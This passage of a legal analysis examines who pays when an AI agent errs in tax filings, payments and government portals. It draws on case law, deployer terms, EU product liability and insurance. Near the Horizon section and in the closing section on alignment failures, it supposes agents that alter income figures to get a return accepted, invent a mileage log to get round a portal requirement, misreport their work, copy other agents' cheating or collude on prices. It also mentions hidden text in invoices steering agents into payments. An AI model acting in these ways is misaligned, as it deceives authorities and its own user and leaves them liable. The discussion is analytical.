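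In Britain she could amend her return for up to 12 months after the filing deadline. After that, she could usually reclaim the overpaid tax within four years of the end of the tax year.

The rules on recovering fees and charges vary. In England, a person who pays money because of a mistake can generally recover it, even if she was careless. The courts have accepted this since *Kelly v Solari* (1841), in which an insurance company paid out on a life policy because its directors had forgotten it had lapsed. If the delivery firm's agent pays the same road charge twice, the firm should therefore be able to recover the second payment, unless the law that created the charge has its own refund procedure. But in many American states, someone who pays a public body voluntarily and with full knowledge of the facts can't recover the money just because she misunderstood the law.

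The US patent office may refund a fee paid by mistake if the applicant asks within two years, but not a fee that the applicant paid and later regretted. If the city that sold the electrician a $900 permit had the same rule, the dispute would be about whether she had made a mistake or changed her mind. Her narrow instruction, "renew my licence", would be good evidence of a mistake, whereas a broader one such as "keep my paperwork in order" would not help her much.

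### Payments nobody authorised

She could also ask her bank to refund the $900. Under US federal law, a credit-card holder owes at most $50 if another person uses her card without actual, implied or apparent authority and she does not benefit. The law also limits a consumer's loss on debit-card and other electronic payments from her account if another person made the payment without actual authority and she did not benefit. Her share of that loss can be as low as $50, but it rises if she is slow to report it.

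These rules fit a thief much better than an AI agent. If the agent is the electrician's tool, no other person made the payment, so she made it herself. Even if a court treated the deployer as the other person, a debit payment wouldn't count as unauthorised if she had given the deployer the means to make it, unless she had already told the bank to stop accepting such payments. If she paid by credit card, she could argue that the agent had no authority to buy a permit, but the bank might reply that the login gave it apparent authority and that she benefited from the permit.

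If a fraudster steals a customer's card details and pays with them, someone else has clearly made the payment, and the bank bears most of the loss. It is less clear who bears the loss if a fraudster plants hidden text that makes the customer's own AI agent send the money. The fraudster caused the payment, but the agent made it with access that the customer had given it.

British law depends more on consent. A bank must normally refund a payment that its customer did not authorise, if she reports it without undue delay and within 13 months. The bank has to prove that she authorised it, and a record that someone used her card or login isn't always enough. But a customer who was grossly negligent with her security details can lose the whole amount. A user whose agent went beyond her instructions could argue that she never consented to the payment. The bank would reply that she had agreed to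 treat entry of the correct code as consent and had let the agent enter it.

A refund from the bank doesn't settle matters with the government. If the bank reverses the $900, the city can cancel the permit with little harm. But if it reverses a tax payment, the tax is unpaid again, and interest and penalties may follow. A user whose agent paid the right tax from the wrong account should therefore be careful about telling the bank that the payment was unauthorised.

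### Which public systems have a cancel button

Under an exchange's rule, an official can cancel a deal on the same day by comparing two prices. None of these government procedures works quite like that, but the sealed-bid procedure comes closest, because an official looks for prices that seem wrong and has to act on them. Several American systems let users undo actions, but on very different terms.

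| What the agent did | How the user can undo it | Time limit | Must she show a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made a sealed bid to a federal agency | Correct or withdraw the bid | Usually before the award | Yes |
| Scheduled a payment through the IRS's Direct Pay website | Cancel it online | Two business days before the payment date | No |
| Overpaid income tax | Claim a refund | Three years from filing or two from payment, whichever is later | She must show that she overpaid |
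| Paid a patent fee that wasn't due | Ask for a refund | Two years from payment | Yes |
| Claimed a Social Security retirement pension | Withdraw the claim and repay the benefits | 12 months | No |

*Some ways to undo an agent's act on US federal systems.*

The pension rule is useful when AI agents make mistakes, although Congress and the Social Security Administration did not design it for that purpose. Suppose a woman of 62 asks her agent how much pension she would get, and it applies for the pension instead. Claiming that early can cut her monthly payments by up to 30 per cent for life. She can withdraw the application within a year without proving whose error it was, as long as she repays what she has received. She can do this only once, even if the agent repeats the mistake.

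Governments can allow more time than exchanges for undoing mistakes. Tax returns aren't resold within seconds, as assets on an exchange can be, so a refund two years later usually harms no one else. The exceptions are cases where other people, such as rival bidders or an applicant who was refused the last permit, have relied on the act.

Some choices on a form become final once a deadline passes. A married couple in the United States can file one joint tax return or two separate ones. If an agent files jointly for them, they can amend the return after the deadline to correct a wrong income figure, but they generally can't switch to separate returns. Each spouse is normally liable for all the tax on the joint return, including tax on income that the other hid.

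## Who answers when the government's system is wrong?

A government's chatbot may give the wrong deadline, or its API may return last year's income limit. A business often has to pay for errors like these, as Air Canada did, but it can limit its liability by contract. The Tokyo Stock Exchange had done this for its bug. A government can often refuse to pay even if the citizen did nothing wrong.

### Wrong advice from American officials

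The best starting point is the US Supreme Court's 1947 decision in *Federal Crop Ins. Corporation v. Merrill*. In 1945, farmers in Idaho applied for crop insurance from a government-owned corporation. They told its local committee that 400 of their 460 acres of spring wheat were on land already sown with winter wheat, and the committee advised them that the whole crop was insurable. Drought destroyed most of it that July. The corporation refused to pay because its regulations excluded reseeded wheat.

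The court assumed that a private insurer would have had to pay. But the corporation had published its regulations in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, so they bound the farmers whether or not anyone had read them. Four of the nine judges dissented, including Robert Jackson, who wrote that a farmer trying to keep up with the Register "would never get time to plant any crops".

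Later claimants relied on estoppel, arguing that the government couldn't go back on its advice after leading them to act on it. In *Heckler v. Community Health Services* (1984), a non-profit home care provider received its payments from Medicare, the US health programme mainly for older people, through an insurance company. It asked the insurer whether it could claim for staff whose wages another federal grant covered, and a manager there said it could. The provider received $71,480 over three years and greatly expanded its services before the government demanded the money back.

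The US Supreme Court sided with the government because the provider was losing only money it should never have had, the provider knew that the insurer couldn't decide questions of policy, and the advice was oral. But the court declined to say that estoppel could never apply against the government, because citizens have an interest in "some minimum standard of decency, honor, and reliability".

The Supreme Court went further in *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990). Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder, drew a disability pension for poor eyesight and drove a school bus. When he had the chance to work overtime, he asked a Navy personnel office how much he could earn without losing the pension. The office told him that he would lose it only if he earned too much two years in a row, and gave him an official form with the same rule. But Congress had cut the period to one year in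 1982. Richmond worked the overtime and lost six months' pension, worth $3,993.

The Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only if a statute authorizes it, so the court held that wrong advice can't entitle anyone to a payment that a statute forbids. It also feared that officials would give less advice if the government had to pay for their mistakes. Justice Stevens agreed with the result but called the constitutional argument "a red herring", because Congress had already set money aside for these pensions.

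Suing for damages wouldn't have helped Richmond either. The federal statute that lets people sue the government for its employees' wrongs excludes claims of misrepresentation, which was the basis of Moffatt's claim against Air Canada. An archived US Department of Justice manual, *209. Estoppel*, notes that the Supreme Court has never held the federal government estopped.

### Promises by English public bodies

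English law gives more weight to fairness. If a public body makes someone a clear promise, that person may have a "legitimate expectation" that the body will keep it, and a court can sometimes enforce that expectation. In the leading case, *Coughlan* (1999), a health authority promised a severely disabled woman that she could live in a particular care home for as long as she chose, then decided to close the home. The Court of Appeal held that breaking the promise would be so unfair that it was an abuse of power.

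The limits are strict, though. In a 1989 tax case, *MFK Underwriting*, the High Court held that a taxpayer who wants to rely on the tax authority's answer must disclose all relevant facts and make clear that she wants a considered ruling. The answer must also be clear and unqualified. A court generally won't order a public body to do something it has no legal power to do. If a benefit's rules exclude a claimant, a wrong answer from the benefits office usually won't entitle her to it, so she may end up no better off than Richmond.

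### When an agency's chatbot misleads the user's agent

Suppose the electrician's agent asks a tax authority's chatbot whether she can deduct the whole cost of her van. The chatbot wrongly answers yes, and the agent claims the deduction without the electrician ever seeing the exchange.

If she is American, she almost certainly still owes the tax. She has the same problem as the care provider in *Heckler*, because paying it leaves her where the correct answer would have left her. She has a better chance of avoiding a penalty. The IRS must cancel a penalty caused by wrong written advice from an "officer or employee" if the taxpayer asked in writing, gave accurate information and reasonably relied on the answer. A chatbot is neither, so she might have to argue more generally that she had reasonable cause.

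The court in *Heckler* preferred written advice because writing makes its author reflect and lets others check it. A chatbot's answer is in writing, but nobody reflected on it, and it may be different the next time someone asks. A person who wants to hold the government to that answer would also have to show that she relied on it. If her AI agent is only a tool, it can't rely on anything, so a court would have to treat her decision to trust the agent as reliance on whatever the agent read.

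Missing a deadline could cost her more, because she might lose money she was entitled to. A 1989 law lets the Social Security Administration treat someone as having applied earlier for certain benefits if she failed to apply because an "officer or employee" of the agency misinformed her. That phrase again fits a chatbot badly, and it fits America.gov even worse, because the wrong answer might not come from the Social Security Administration at all. Richmond had a similar problem at his first hearing, where a review board pointed out that the Navy, not the agency that paid his pension, had misinformed him.

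In England, her agent could easily give the chatbot all the facts. But a general-purpose chatbot doesn't give considered rulings, and a notice that its answers may be wrong would probably count as a qualification. An API that returns "balance due: £0" for her own account would give her a stronger argument, because that answer is specific, unqualified and apparently official. She would usually have to make that argument by judicial review in the High Court, normally within three months, and the case could easily cost more than the tax on a van.

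An agency that had to pay for every wrong answer might switch its chatbot off, just as officials might give less advice. But an agency can test a chatbot before launch and correct it centrally, which it can't do with thousands of employees. One fault may also mislead thousands of people in the same way. Cancelling those people's penalties while still collecting the tax they owe would cost the agency little and give it a reason to test.

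### The letter that wasn't a decision

In Australia, an official letter may have no legal effect if the responsible official never made the decision it appears to contain. The Federal Court case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) concerned Joseph Pintarich, who had filed several tax returns late. In November 2014 he owed A$1,156,787.72, including about A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the tax office to cancel the interest.

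The officer handling the request typed some details into a computer template, which generated a letter that he didn't read before it went out. The tax office agreed in the letter to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, an amount "inclusive of" estimated interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later told him the letter was a mistake and, in 2016, cancelled only a small part of the interest.

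All three judges thought Pintarich had given the letter its natural meaning, but two of them ruled against him. They thought a decision generally requires a mental process that reaches a conclusion, and then an outward act that expresses it. The officer hadn't reached a conclusion about the interest. He wrongly believed that he had no authority to cancel so much. The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair but thought such a case was "unlikely to arise very often".

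Justice Kerr disagreed on both points. He reasoned that if the officer had dictated a letter, then signed and sent it without noticing a typing error, it would still have been his decision. Kerr would have asked whether the officer was doing his normal job and whether the world at large would take the letter for a decision. The bank, too, had relied on the letter. Kerr also expected more cases like this one as agencies automate, and wrote that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static".

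Pintarich might have done better by arguing estoppel or contract, but his lawyers raised these arguments only after the appeal judges asked about them, and the court held that this was too late. In October 2018, Australia's highest court refused to hear a further appeal, according to The Tax Institute (2018), a professional body.

Suppose the electrician's agent asks an Australian tax API to cancel the interest on her debt, and the authority's software replies "Request approved" without any official being involved. On the majority's reasoning, there may be no decision, because nobody reached a conclusion. The authority could then disown the approval, even though the electrician could be responsible for a return she never read.

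A citizen could also use the same reasoning against the government, by arguing that an automated refusal wasn't a decision either. Legislatures can avoid both problems by providing that a program's output counts as the agency's decision, as Australia has done for business name registration. The majority also described its test as what a decision "generally" involves, so a later court could treat a system designed to decide by itself differently from a letter containing an error. Kerr's approach is better suited to automated systems. Like the German ruling on the passenger called "not yet known", it depends on how people would read the message.

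### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

One of the worst British examples of a faulty official system is Horizon, the accounting software that the state-owned Post Office required its branches to use. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run many of the branches, had to cover any unexplained shortfall with their own money.

Lee Castleton ran a Post Office branch in Yorkshire where the Horizon accounting system showed shortfalls of about £25,000. He blamed the software and had repeatedly called the helpline. The Post Office sued, and in 2007 a High Court judge held that because Castleton had signed the branch's accounts, he had to prove them wrong. He had no lawyer and couldn't examine the system's inner workings. He lost and went bankrupt after the court ordered him to pay £321,000 in costs.

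Prosecutors charged more than 900 subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015, and courts convicted hundreds of innocent people, as Dillon recounts in *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal*. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls, and that staff at Fujitsu, which built the system, could change branch accounts remotely. Parliament quashed most of the convictions in 2024.

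The Act did not cover cases brought by the government's own benefits department, which had prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters. Reviews of those cases were still under way in late July 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

A rule of evidence made these cases easier for prosecutors to win. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer was working properly before they could use its records. Parliament repealed that requirement, and courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the Ministry of Justice explains in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that anyone without access to the system is unlikely to be able to get that evidence.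 The subpostmasters could see a shortfall on the screen but not the code or error records that might have explained it.

Some subpostmasters entered false figures because they couldn't balance the accounts otherwise, and were then charged with false accounting. An AI agent could put its user in the same position. If a portal rejects the electrician's return until her income matches a wrong figure in its records, a persistent agent might change the income to get it accepted. The return would then agree with the faulty record and seem to confirm it.

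### Reform of the presumption

By mid-2026, reform in England and Wales had got as far as draft court rules. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence in January 2025. In March 2026 members of the House of Lords proposed an amendment to abolish the presumption and admit computer evidence only if nobody challenged it, nobody reasonably could, or the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. They withdrew the amendment after the minister offered to address the problem through rules of criminal procedure, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). One of them, Lord Arbuthnot, told the House that criminal courts in France, Germany and India "have not ground to a halt" even though all three countries demand more proof of reliability.

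The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee approved a draft on 1 May for ministers to discuss with those members. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record concern about the "potentially severe consequences" of having to prove in every case that a computer had worked. That concern is fair, since courts handle huge numbers of driving offences that depend on routine machine records. But the draft was meant to help people comply with existing statutes on evidence, which is much less than abolishing the presumption. The committee signed new rules on 12 June, and the *12 June 2026 minutes* (2026) don't mention computer evidence.

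These rules would apply only to criminal trials. Most disputes about a tax return or an overpaid benefit go to a tribunal or civil court, as Castleton's case did. Arbuthnot asked the minister to change the civil rules too.

### Which computer made the mistake?

Suppose the deployer's log shows that the electrician's agent sent an income of 4,100, but the authority's database contains 41,000. One of the two systems made a mistake, and the evidence is in several places.

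| What is in dispute | The user has | The deployer has | The agency has |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she asked for | Her messages | Her messages and its own standing instructions | Nothing |
| What the agency's system showed the agent | Usually nothing | The page or API response, if it kept a copy | Its own record of what it sent, if it kept one |
| What the agent submitted | A receipt | The outgoing request | The request as it arrived, and the stored return |
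| What the agency's software did next | Nothing | Nothing | Error logs and the version of the program in use |

*Who is likely to hold the evidence about a disputed filing.*

She is better placed than Castleton in one respect, because the deployer may have a record that the government doesn't control. The most useful part of that record is the outgoing request, which shows the number the agent sent. The agent's account of its steps is much weaker evidence because it may be wrong. But the deployer isn't neutral, since it may owe her money if its agent made the mistake.

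The agency's records can also be unreliable. A bug at the courts service for England and Wales caused evidence to be lost, overwritten or apparently lost, according to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*. A similar fault could affect both the return and the logs that would reveal the fault.

A presumption that computers work properly doesn't help when two computers disagree, because each side can claim it. The result then depends on who has the burden of proof. In both the United States and Britain, a taxpayer who disputes the authority's assessment generally has to show that it is wrong, so the electrician loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. In Britain, the authority has to prove that she was careless before it can charge a penalty for carelessness, and in a criminal case the prosecution has to prove her guilt.

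A judge might reasonably suspect the AI agent first. Ordinary filing software usually does the same thing every time, so the authority can enter the figure 4,100 again and show that the software stores 4,100. The filer's agent is less consistent, so she can't test it that way. The authority's test isn't conclusive, though, because some faults appear only under heavy traffic or in a version of the program that the authority has since replaced.

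American courts may adopt stricter requirements for AI evidence. A proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply the reliability standard for expert testimony to AI-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert, according to the Texas Law Review essay *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*. The responsible federal committee reviewed the proposal in May 2026. Such a rule could make it harder for the electrician to use her agent's explanation of what happened. It should matter less for a copy of the outgoing request, which records a number and doesn't depend on the AI's judgment.

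A fairer rule would require her to produce specific evidence of a discrepancy, such as that request. The authority would then have to show that its system had received and stored the figure correctly, because only the authority can examine its own software. According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron asked in the Lords debate how someone harmed by a glitch could make their case without proper access to the system.

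Until the law changes, how soon she can discover the error depends largely on the receipt. If it repeats the figures the authority stored, she or her agent can spot the extra zero the same day. If it contains only a reference number, she may not learn of the error until the tax bill arrives. By then the deployer may have deleted the request, unless it had a duty to keep it.

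## Can the user recover the loss from the agent's maker?

When a filing goes wrong, the agency almost always pursues the user first. If the electrician is American, the IRS will collect the tax, interest and any penalty from her because the return is in her name. She then has to recover what she can from the deployer or the developer. Wayne Lee, the surgeon whose returns never reached the IRS, sued his accountant and got a settlement, but a user whose AI agent made the mistake will find it harder to get compensation.

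### What the user agrees to

The user's most obvious claim is for breach of contract, since she paid the deployer for a service that went wrong. But the deployer wrote the contract, and its terms can make her responsible for what the agent does. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, make the user of its agents "responsible for actions they take" on her behalf. They also require her to set suitable limits, review what the agents do, and take any payment errors up with her bank. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the user responsible for "all Actions" and warn that Actions may not "operate as you intended".

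UNCITRAL's Model Law can attribute an agent's bid to the user, but it leaves her free to claim against the provider. These clauses seem designed to defeat that claim too.

Even if the user has a claim, the terms limit how much she can recover. Outside Europe, OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) cap the company's total liability at what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months, or $100 if that is more. Anthropic uses six months instead of 12. Both companies also exclude indirect and consequential losses, and Anthropic excludes direct ones as far as the law allows. A deployer could argue that a tax penalty is a consequential loss, although it is a very predictable result of a wrong return.

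Under Anthropic's terms, the user must also cover the company's losses from her use of the service. If a city sued Anthropic over something the electrician's agent had done, Anthropic could try to recover the cost from her. OpenAI's terms require this only of businesses and organisations, which might include a self-employed electrician.

If she bought her assistant from a smaller company that uses one of these developers' models, she has no contract with the developer. The smaller company's terms may still protect the developer, because companies often extend their liability limits to their suppliers, as OpenAI and Anthropic both do.

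Some companies accept more responsibility. Intuit has long promised TurboTax users that it will pay any penalty and interest caused by a calculation error in the tax program. A deployer whose agent uses a well-tested program could perhaps make the same promise about arithmetic. The promise would be much riskier for an agent that reads invoices and decides what counts as income.

### When the terms don't hold

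The Future of Privacy Forum mentions a suggestion that US courts might refuse to enforce terms that put all the responsibility on the user, because such terms could be unconscionable. Terms are generally unconscionable if they are extremely one-sided and the customer had no real choice about them. The argument is plausible, but a court might accept a low liability cap for a cheap service.

California law, which governs OpenAI's terms outside Europe, doesn't let a company excuse itself in advance from liability for its own fraud or wilful wrongdoing. So a liability cap shouldn't protect a deployer that designed its agent to inflate deductions, but it may well protect one that was careless.

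Consumer law also restricts what companies can promise in advertising. DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", and the US Federal Trade Commission brought a case alleging that the company had never tested whether its service was as good as a human lawyer. A final order in 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and stop making such claims without evidence. The electrician can't make the commission take up her case, but many state laws let consumers themselves sue over deceptive advertising.

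Users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK get better terms under OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*. The company promises "reasonable skill and care" and accepts responsibility for losses that its breach of the terms causes, with no cap for consumers. However, an addendum for "commercial or business use" brings back the 12-month cap and California law.

That addendum could decide the electrician's case. She is an individual with an ordinary subscription, but the return is about her trade, so OpenAI could call it business use. A parent who used the same assistant to claim child benefit wouldn't face the cap.

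In Australia, consumer guarantees apply to most services that cost up to A$100,000, even if the customer buys them for a business. A company generally can't contract out of the guarantee of due care and skill for a service that people ordinarily buy for personal use. Mallesons says that inaccurate statements by a customer-facing agent could also breach the law on misleading conduct. An Australian electrician whose AI assistant wrongly told her "Your return has been filed" would therefore have a reasonable claim.

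### Negligence and California's AB 316

The electrician could also sue for negligence, even against a developer she has no contract with. Her main problem is that she has lost only money. American and English courts are reluctant to award damages in negligence for pure economic loss, which is financial loss that doesn't result from injury or property damage. In *Sheen v. Wells Fargo Bank* (2022), a homeowner who had lost his house alleged that the bank had mishandled his requests to change his loans. The California Supreme Court held that the bank had no duty in negligence to protect him from pure economic loss.

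Accountants and lawyers are an exception, because clients hire them to look after their financial or legal interests. The electrician would have to persuade a court that the deployer had taken on a similar role. OpenAI tells users not to rely on its output "as a substitute for professional advice", which makes that harder.

California has removed one defence to such claims. Under the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" AI can't argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Assembly Bill 316, which added the section, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

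The claimant must still prove the rest of her case. In a negligence claim, that means showing that:

- the defendant owed her a duty to protect her from this kind of loss
- it failed to take reasonable care
- that failure caused the loss

The defendant can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or blame someone else, including the electrician if she approved the return without reading it.

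A deployer can't argue that its agent acted by itself, but it could bring back part of that banned defence by arguing that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. This argument is unconvincing for ordinary tax errors, because published tests show that models often make them. It would be more persuasive if the agent had done something very strange, though the incidents of 2026 make it harder to call any behaviour by an agent unforeseeable.

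Baker McKenzie, another law firm, expects California courts to rely on existing doctrines about defects, component parts and failures to warn. The component-parts doctrine generally protects a company that supplies a sound part for someone else's defective product. A developer could argue that its model was sound and that the deployer should have given the model a tax program to run. The tests by Han and colleagues would support that argument, since the same models did far better when they could write and revise a program.

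AB 316 also applies to the electrician, because she "used" AI. If her agent harms someone else and that person sues her in California, she can't defend herself by arguing that the agent caused the harm autonomously.

### The EU's new product liability rules

American courts still disagree about whether software is a product for strict liability. In the European Union, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) classifies software as a product, even if it runs in the cloud, and treats an AI company as the manufacturer of its software. A person harmed by a defect doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless.

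The rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put them into national law. An assistant that went on sale earlier is still covered by the 1985 directive. Since deployers replace the models in their assistants every few months, courts may have to decide when an updated assistant becomes a new product.

Much of the directive suits AI agents. A company that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm, and it can't make a defective product safe by adding warnings. If a security weakness makes an agent defective, a fraudster exploiting it, for example with hidden text in an invoice, doesn't reduce the deployer's liability. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. A contract can't cap liability for these claims.

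But the directive covers only these kinds of damage to individuals:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work
- destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes

Under the directive, pure economic loss doesn't trigger liability by itself. This excludes tax penalties and benefits lost because an agent sent a form late. The definition of a defect is another obstacle, because it depends on whether the product is safe, not on whether it works well.

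The user has one indirect way to recover such losses. When the directive covers the damage, the company must pay for all the material losses that result from it. Suppose a tenant's agent destroys the only copies of her personal records, and she loses a housing benefit because she can't prove her claim. She could argue that the lost benefit resulted from the destruction of her data. The electrician couldn't make the same argument about her invoices, because she uses them for work.

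The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have helped people suing under national fault-based rules by giving them access to evidence about high-risk AI systems and letting courts presume a causal link in some cases. Because national rules sometimes cover financial loss, the directive might have been more useful to someone with a tax penalty. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and formally withdrew it later that year. Europeans who lose only money therefore have to rely mainly on contract and national law.

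### Does the software company count as a tax preparer?

In the United States, people who prepare tax returns for pay can owe penalties for their own mistakes. The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 85-189* (1985) applied this to a software company. The company sold a program for preparing 1983 tax returns but hadn't updated it for a change in depreciation rules. A customer typed in the facts, the program calculated too large a deduction, and the customer paid too little tax.

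The IRS treated the company as the preparer even though nobody there had seen the return, because its program made "substantive determinations" about how the law applied to the customer's facts. A company that provides only typing or other mechanical help is not a preparer. The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 85-187* (1985) took the same approach to a computerised service for tax professionals.

An AI agent can do far more than the 1983 program. The electrician's agent finds the invoices, decides whether the van is deductible and sends the return. The ruling therefore easily covers a deployer that sells an agent specifically for taxes.

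A general-purpose assistant is a harder case. The IRS asked whether the company had put "substantive tax instructions" in its program, but a general model learns about tax from its training data, and its developer may never have written any tax instructions. A preparer must also be paid for preparing returns. The developer of a general assistant could argue that its customers pay for help with many kinds of tasks, but this would not be very convincing if it advertises the assistant for tax returns.

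The agent's larger role may also leave the deployer without an excuse for not keeping records. The IRS spared the 1983 company penalties for failing to keep certain records because it had "no involvement with the actual preparation" of the return. A deployer whose servers run the agent that fills in and submits the return can hardly claim that. If the deployer has to keep a copy of the return or a list of customers, the electrician may find it easier to prove what happened.

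None of this compensates the taxpayer directly. The IRS keeps the penalties, and the ruling gives her no right to sue. She could cite it as evidence that the deployer was doing an accountant's job and owed her an accountant's duty of care, but a court wouldn't have to agree.

Professional licensing doesn't help her much either. A federal appeals court held in *Loving v. IRS* (2014) that the IRS has no power to license ordinary tax preparers, so a careless deployer has no federal licence to lose. A few states have their own rules for preparers.

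### Who pays for a wrong $4,000 refund?

Suppose the electrician pays $20 a month for her assistant. Its agent claims a tax credit she isn't entitled to, and the IRS sends her $4,000. A year later the IRS finds the error. It demands the $4,000 back with interest, and adds a 20 per cent penalty of $800 because nobody checked the claim.

She has to pay the IRS $4,800 plus interest, but most of that isn't legally a loss. She was never entitled to the $4,000, so repaying it puts her where a correct return would have left her, even if she has already spent it. Her loss is the $800 and perhaps the interest. American courts disagree about whether a taxpayer can recover the interest from a careless adviser, since the taxpayer had the use of the money in the meantime.

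Suppose the deployer accepts that its agent was at fault and that a penalty isn't an excluded loss. If its terms cap its liability at one year's fees, it owes her $240 of the $800, and she bears the other $560.

| Her subscription and the terms | Deployer pays | She pays |
|---|---|---|
| Free, with a $100 minimum cap | $100 | $700 |
| $20 a month, six-month cap | $120 | $680 |
| $20 a month, 12-month cap | $240 | $560 |
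| $200 a month, 12-month cap | $800 | $0 |
| Any price, no enforceable cap | $800 | $0 |

*Who bears an $800 penalty if the deployer is liable, after a year's subscription at an assumed price.*

Someone who subscribes in March just to do her taxes would have paid very little by the time the agent files, so she would probably get the $100 minimum.

The deployer may deny fault by pointing out that its terms told the user to review the agent's work. OpenAI sends most disputes to arbitration but lets customers bring individual claims in small-claims court. Jake Moffatt beat Air Canada in that kind of forum, but many people wouldn't go to court over $240.

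The terms also ban class actions, which matters if one fault affects many returns. If 10,000 customers each owed an $800 penalty, they would lose $8 million in total. With a cap of $240 each, the deployer would owe at most $2.4 million, and only if every customer filed a claim. OpenAI's terms allow arbitrators to hear similar claims in batches of up to 50, so those customers would need at least 200 batches.

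The IRS might also penalise the deployer. If the deployer counts as a preparer and should have known that the claim was unreasonable, the current penalty is at least $1,000. The deployer could then owe the government more than four times what it owed its customer.

The cap hurts her much more if the agent makes the opposite mistake. Suppose she was entitled to a $4,000 credit, the agent didn't claim it, and she finds out after the refund deadline. The whole $4,000 is now a real loss. With the same $240 cap, she bears $3,760 of it.

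### How insurers treated these losses in 2026

Liability caps don't bind people who never agreed to them, and some consumers can avoid them. A small deployer may then owe more than it can pay, so its insurance matters to anyone with a claim against it.

Until recently, many insurance policies covered mistakes by AI because they didn't exclude them. The law firm Fenwick notes that software errors could fall under technology errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers a company's liability for mistakes in its products or services. This insurance would apply to a wrong tax return if the client had a valid claim.

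In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the exclusions apply to bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel. A tax penalty is none of these, so the exclusions should make little difference to coverage for losses from incorrect filings.

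An exclusion from the insurer Berkley matters much more because it is also written for errors-and-omissions policies. It excludes loss "based on, arising out of, or attributable to" the use of AI, according to Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* (2026), and its definition of AI seems broad enough to include a spam filter. A company that sells an AI tax agent would have almost no cover for its main business under such a policy. Jones Day advises policyholders to negotiate exceptions for incidental uses of AI and to argue that courts should interpret exclusions narrowly.

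It is unclear how many policies contain these exclusions. In July, Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that she expected insurers to adopt some version quickly in most types of cover. But she thought some insurers might charge extra for the risk instead of excluding it, and said no leading case had yet shown how courts would interpret the exclusions. According to Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, the exclusions were spreading through general liability and errors-and-omissions policies by November, and most brokers' clients hadn't checked their cover.

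Insurers that cover cyberattacks were unsure whether an autonomous AI system fits their policies' definition of an attacker, according to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026). If a private company had run the Medicare statistics portal, it might have had to argue with its insurer about whether OpenAI's agent had "attacked" it.

Some companies see the exclusions as a business opportunity. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reported in October that Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, had raised $10 million to monitor all of a company's AI agents, block bad decisions before they take effect and cover the remaining risk with its own money.

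Harbor's service is for companies that run agents, not for their customers. The electrician's business insurance probably covers a fire caused by faulty wiring but not a penalty on her tax return, so she would most likely have to pay the remaining $560 herself.

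## Which alignment failures would the law miss?

The electrician owed the $800 penalty because the IRS found the error, a penalty rule covered it, and her name was on the return. Many things an AI agent might do wrong don't meet all three conditions. The hardest to deal with are alignment failures, in which the agent does something its developer or user didn't intend, even though no equipment has broken down.

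### A test with four parts

Four questions help to sort these failures:

1. Is there a person or company that the law can hold liable?
2. Does the conduct meet the rule's mental element, or cause the kind of harm the rule requires?
3. Would anyone detect it?
4. Would liability lead the developer to train its models differently?

If the answer to any of the first three questions is no, nobody pays. The fourth question is about prevention. Even if a government made users repay every wrong claim, the next model might make just as many, because the company that trained it would have paid nothing.

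| What the agent does | Liable person? | Mental element or harm? | Detection? | Better training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets round a restriction to finish a task | The user or operator | Repayment yes, offences rarely | Sometimes | Perhaps, through publicity |
| States a falsehood no human knew of | The user | Only if money is due | If another record contradicts it | Little pressure |
| Takes a lawful position the user didn't want | The user, for any tax due | Usually not | Rarely | Pressure may run the other way |
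| Misreports its work to the user | Perhaps the deployer | Only if she suffers a loss | Often late | Little pressure |
| Makes small errors in many filings | Each user | Repayment yes | Rarely, one by one | Only if someone adds them up |
| Copies another agent's cheating | Whoever uses or runs each agent | As for one agent | Depends on shared records | Little pressure |
| Learns to keep prices high | Each firm, in principle | Not without an agreement | Hard | No pressure |

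*Likely answers under the laws described so far, mainly American and British.*

### Getting round a restriction

Suppose the tax portal requires a mileage log for the electrician's van deduction, and she has never kept one. Her agent makes one from her calendar, guessing the distances, and uploads it, and the portal accepts the return.

She owes whatever tax the invented log saved her, but she hasn't committed fraud, because she didn't know the log was invented. The tax authority may never question the log, because an invented one with plausible distances can seem more convincing than a real one with gaps.

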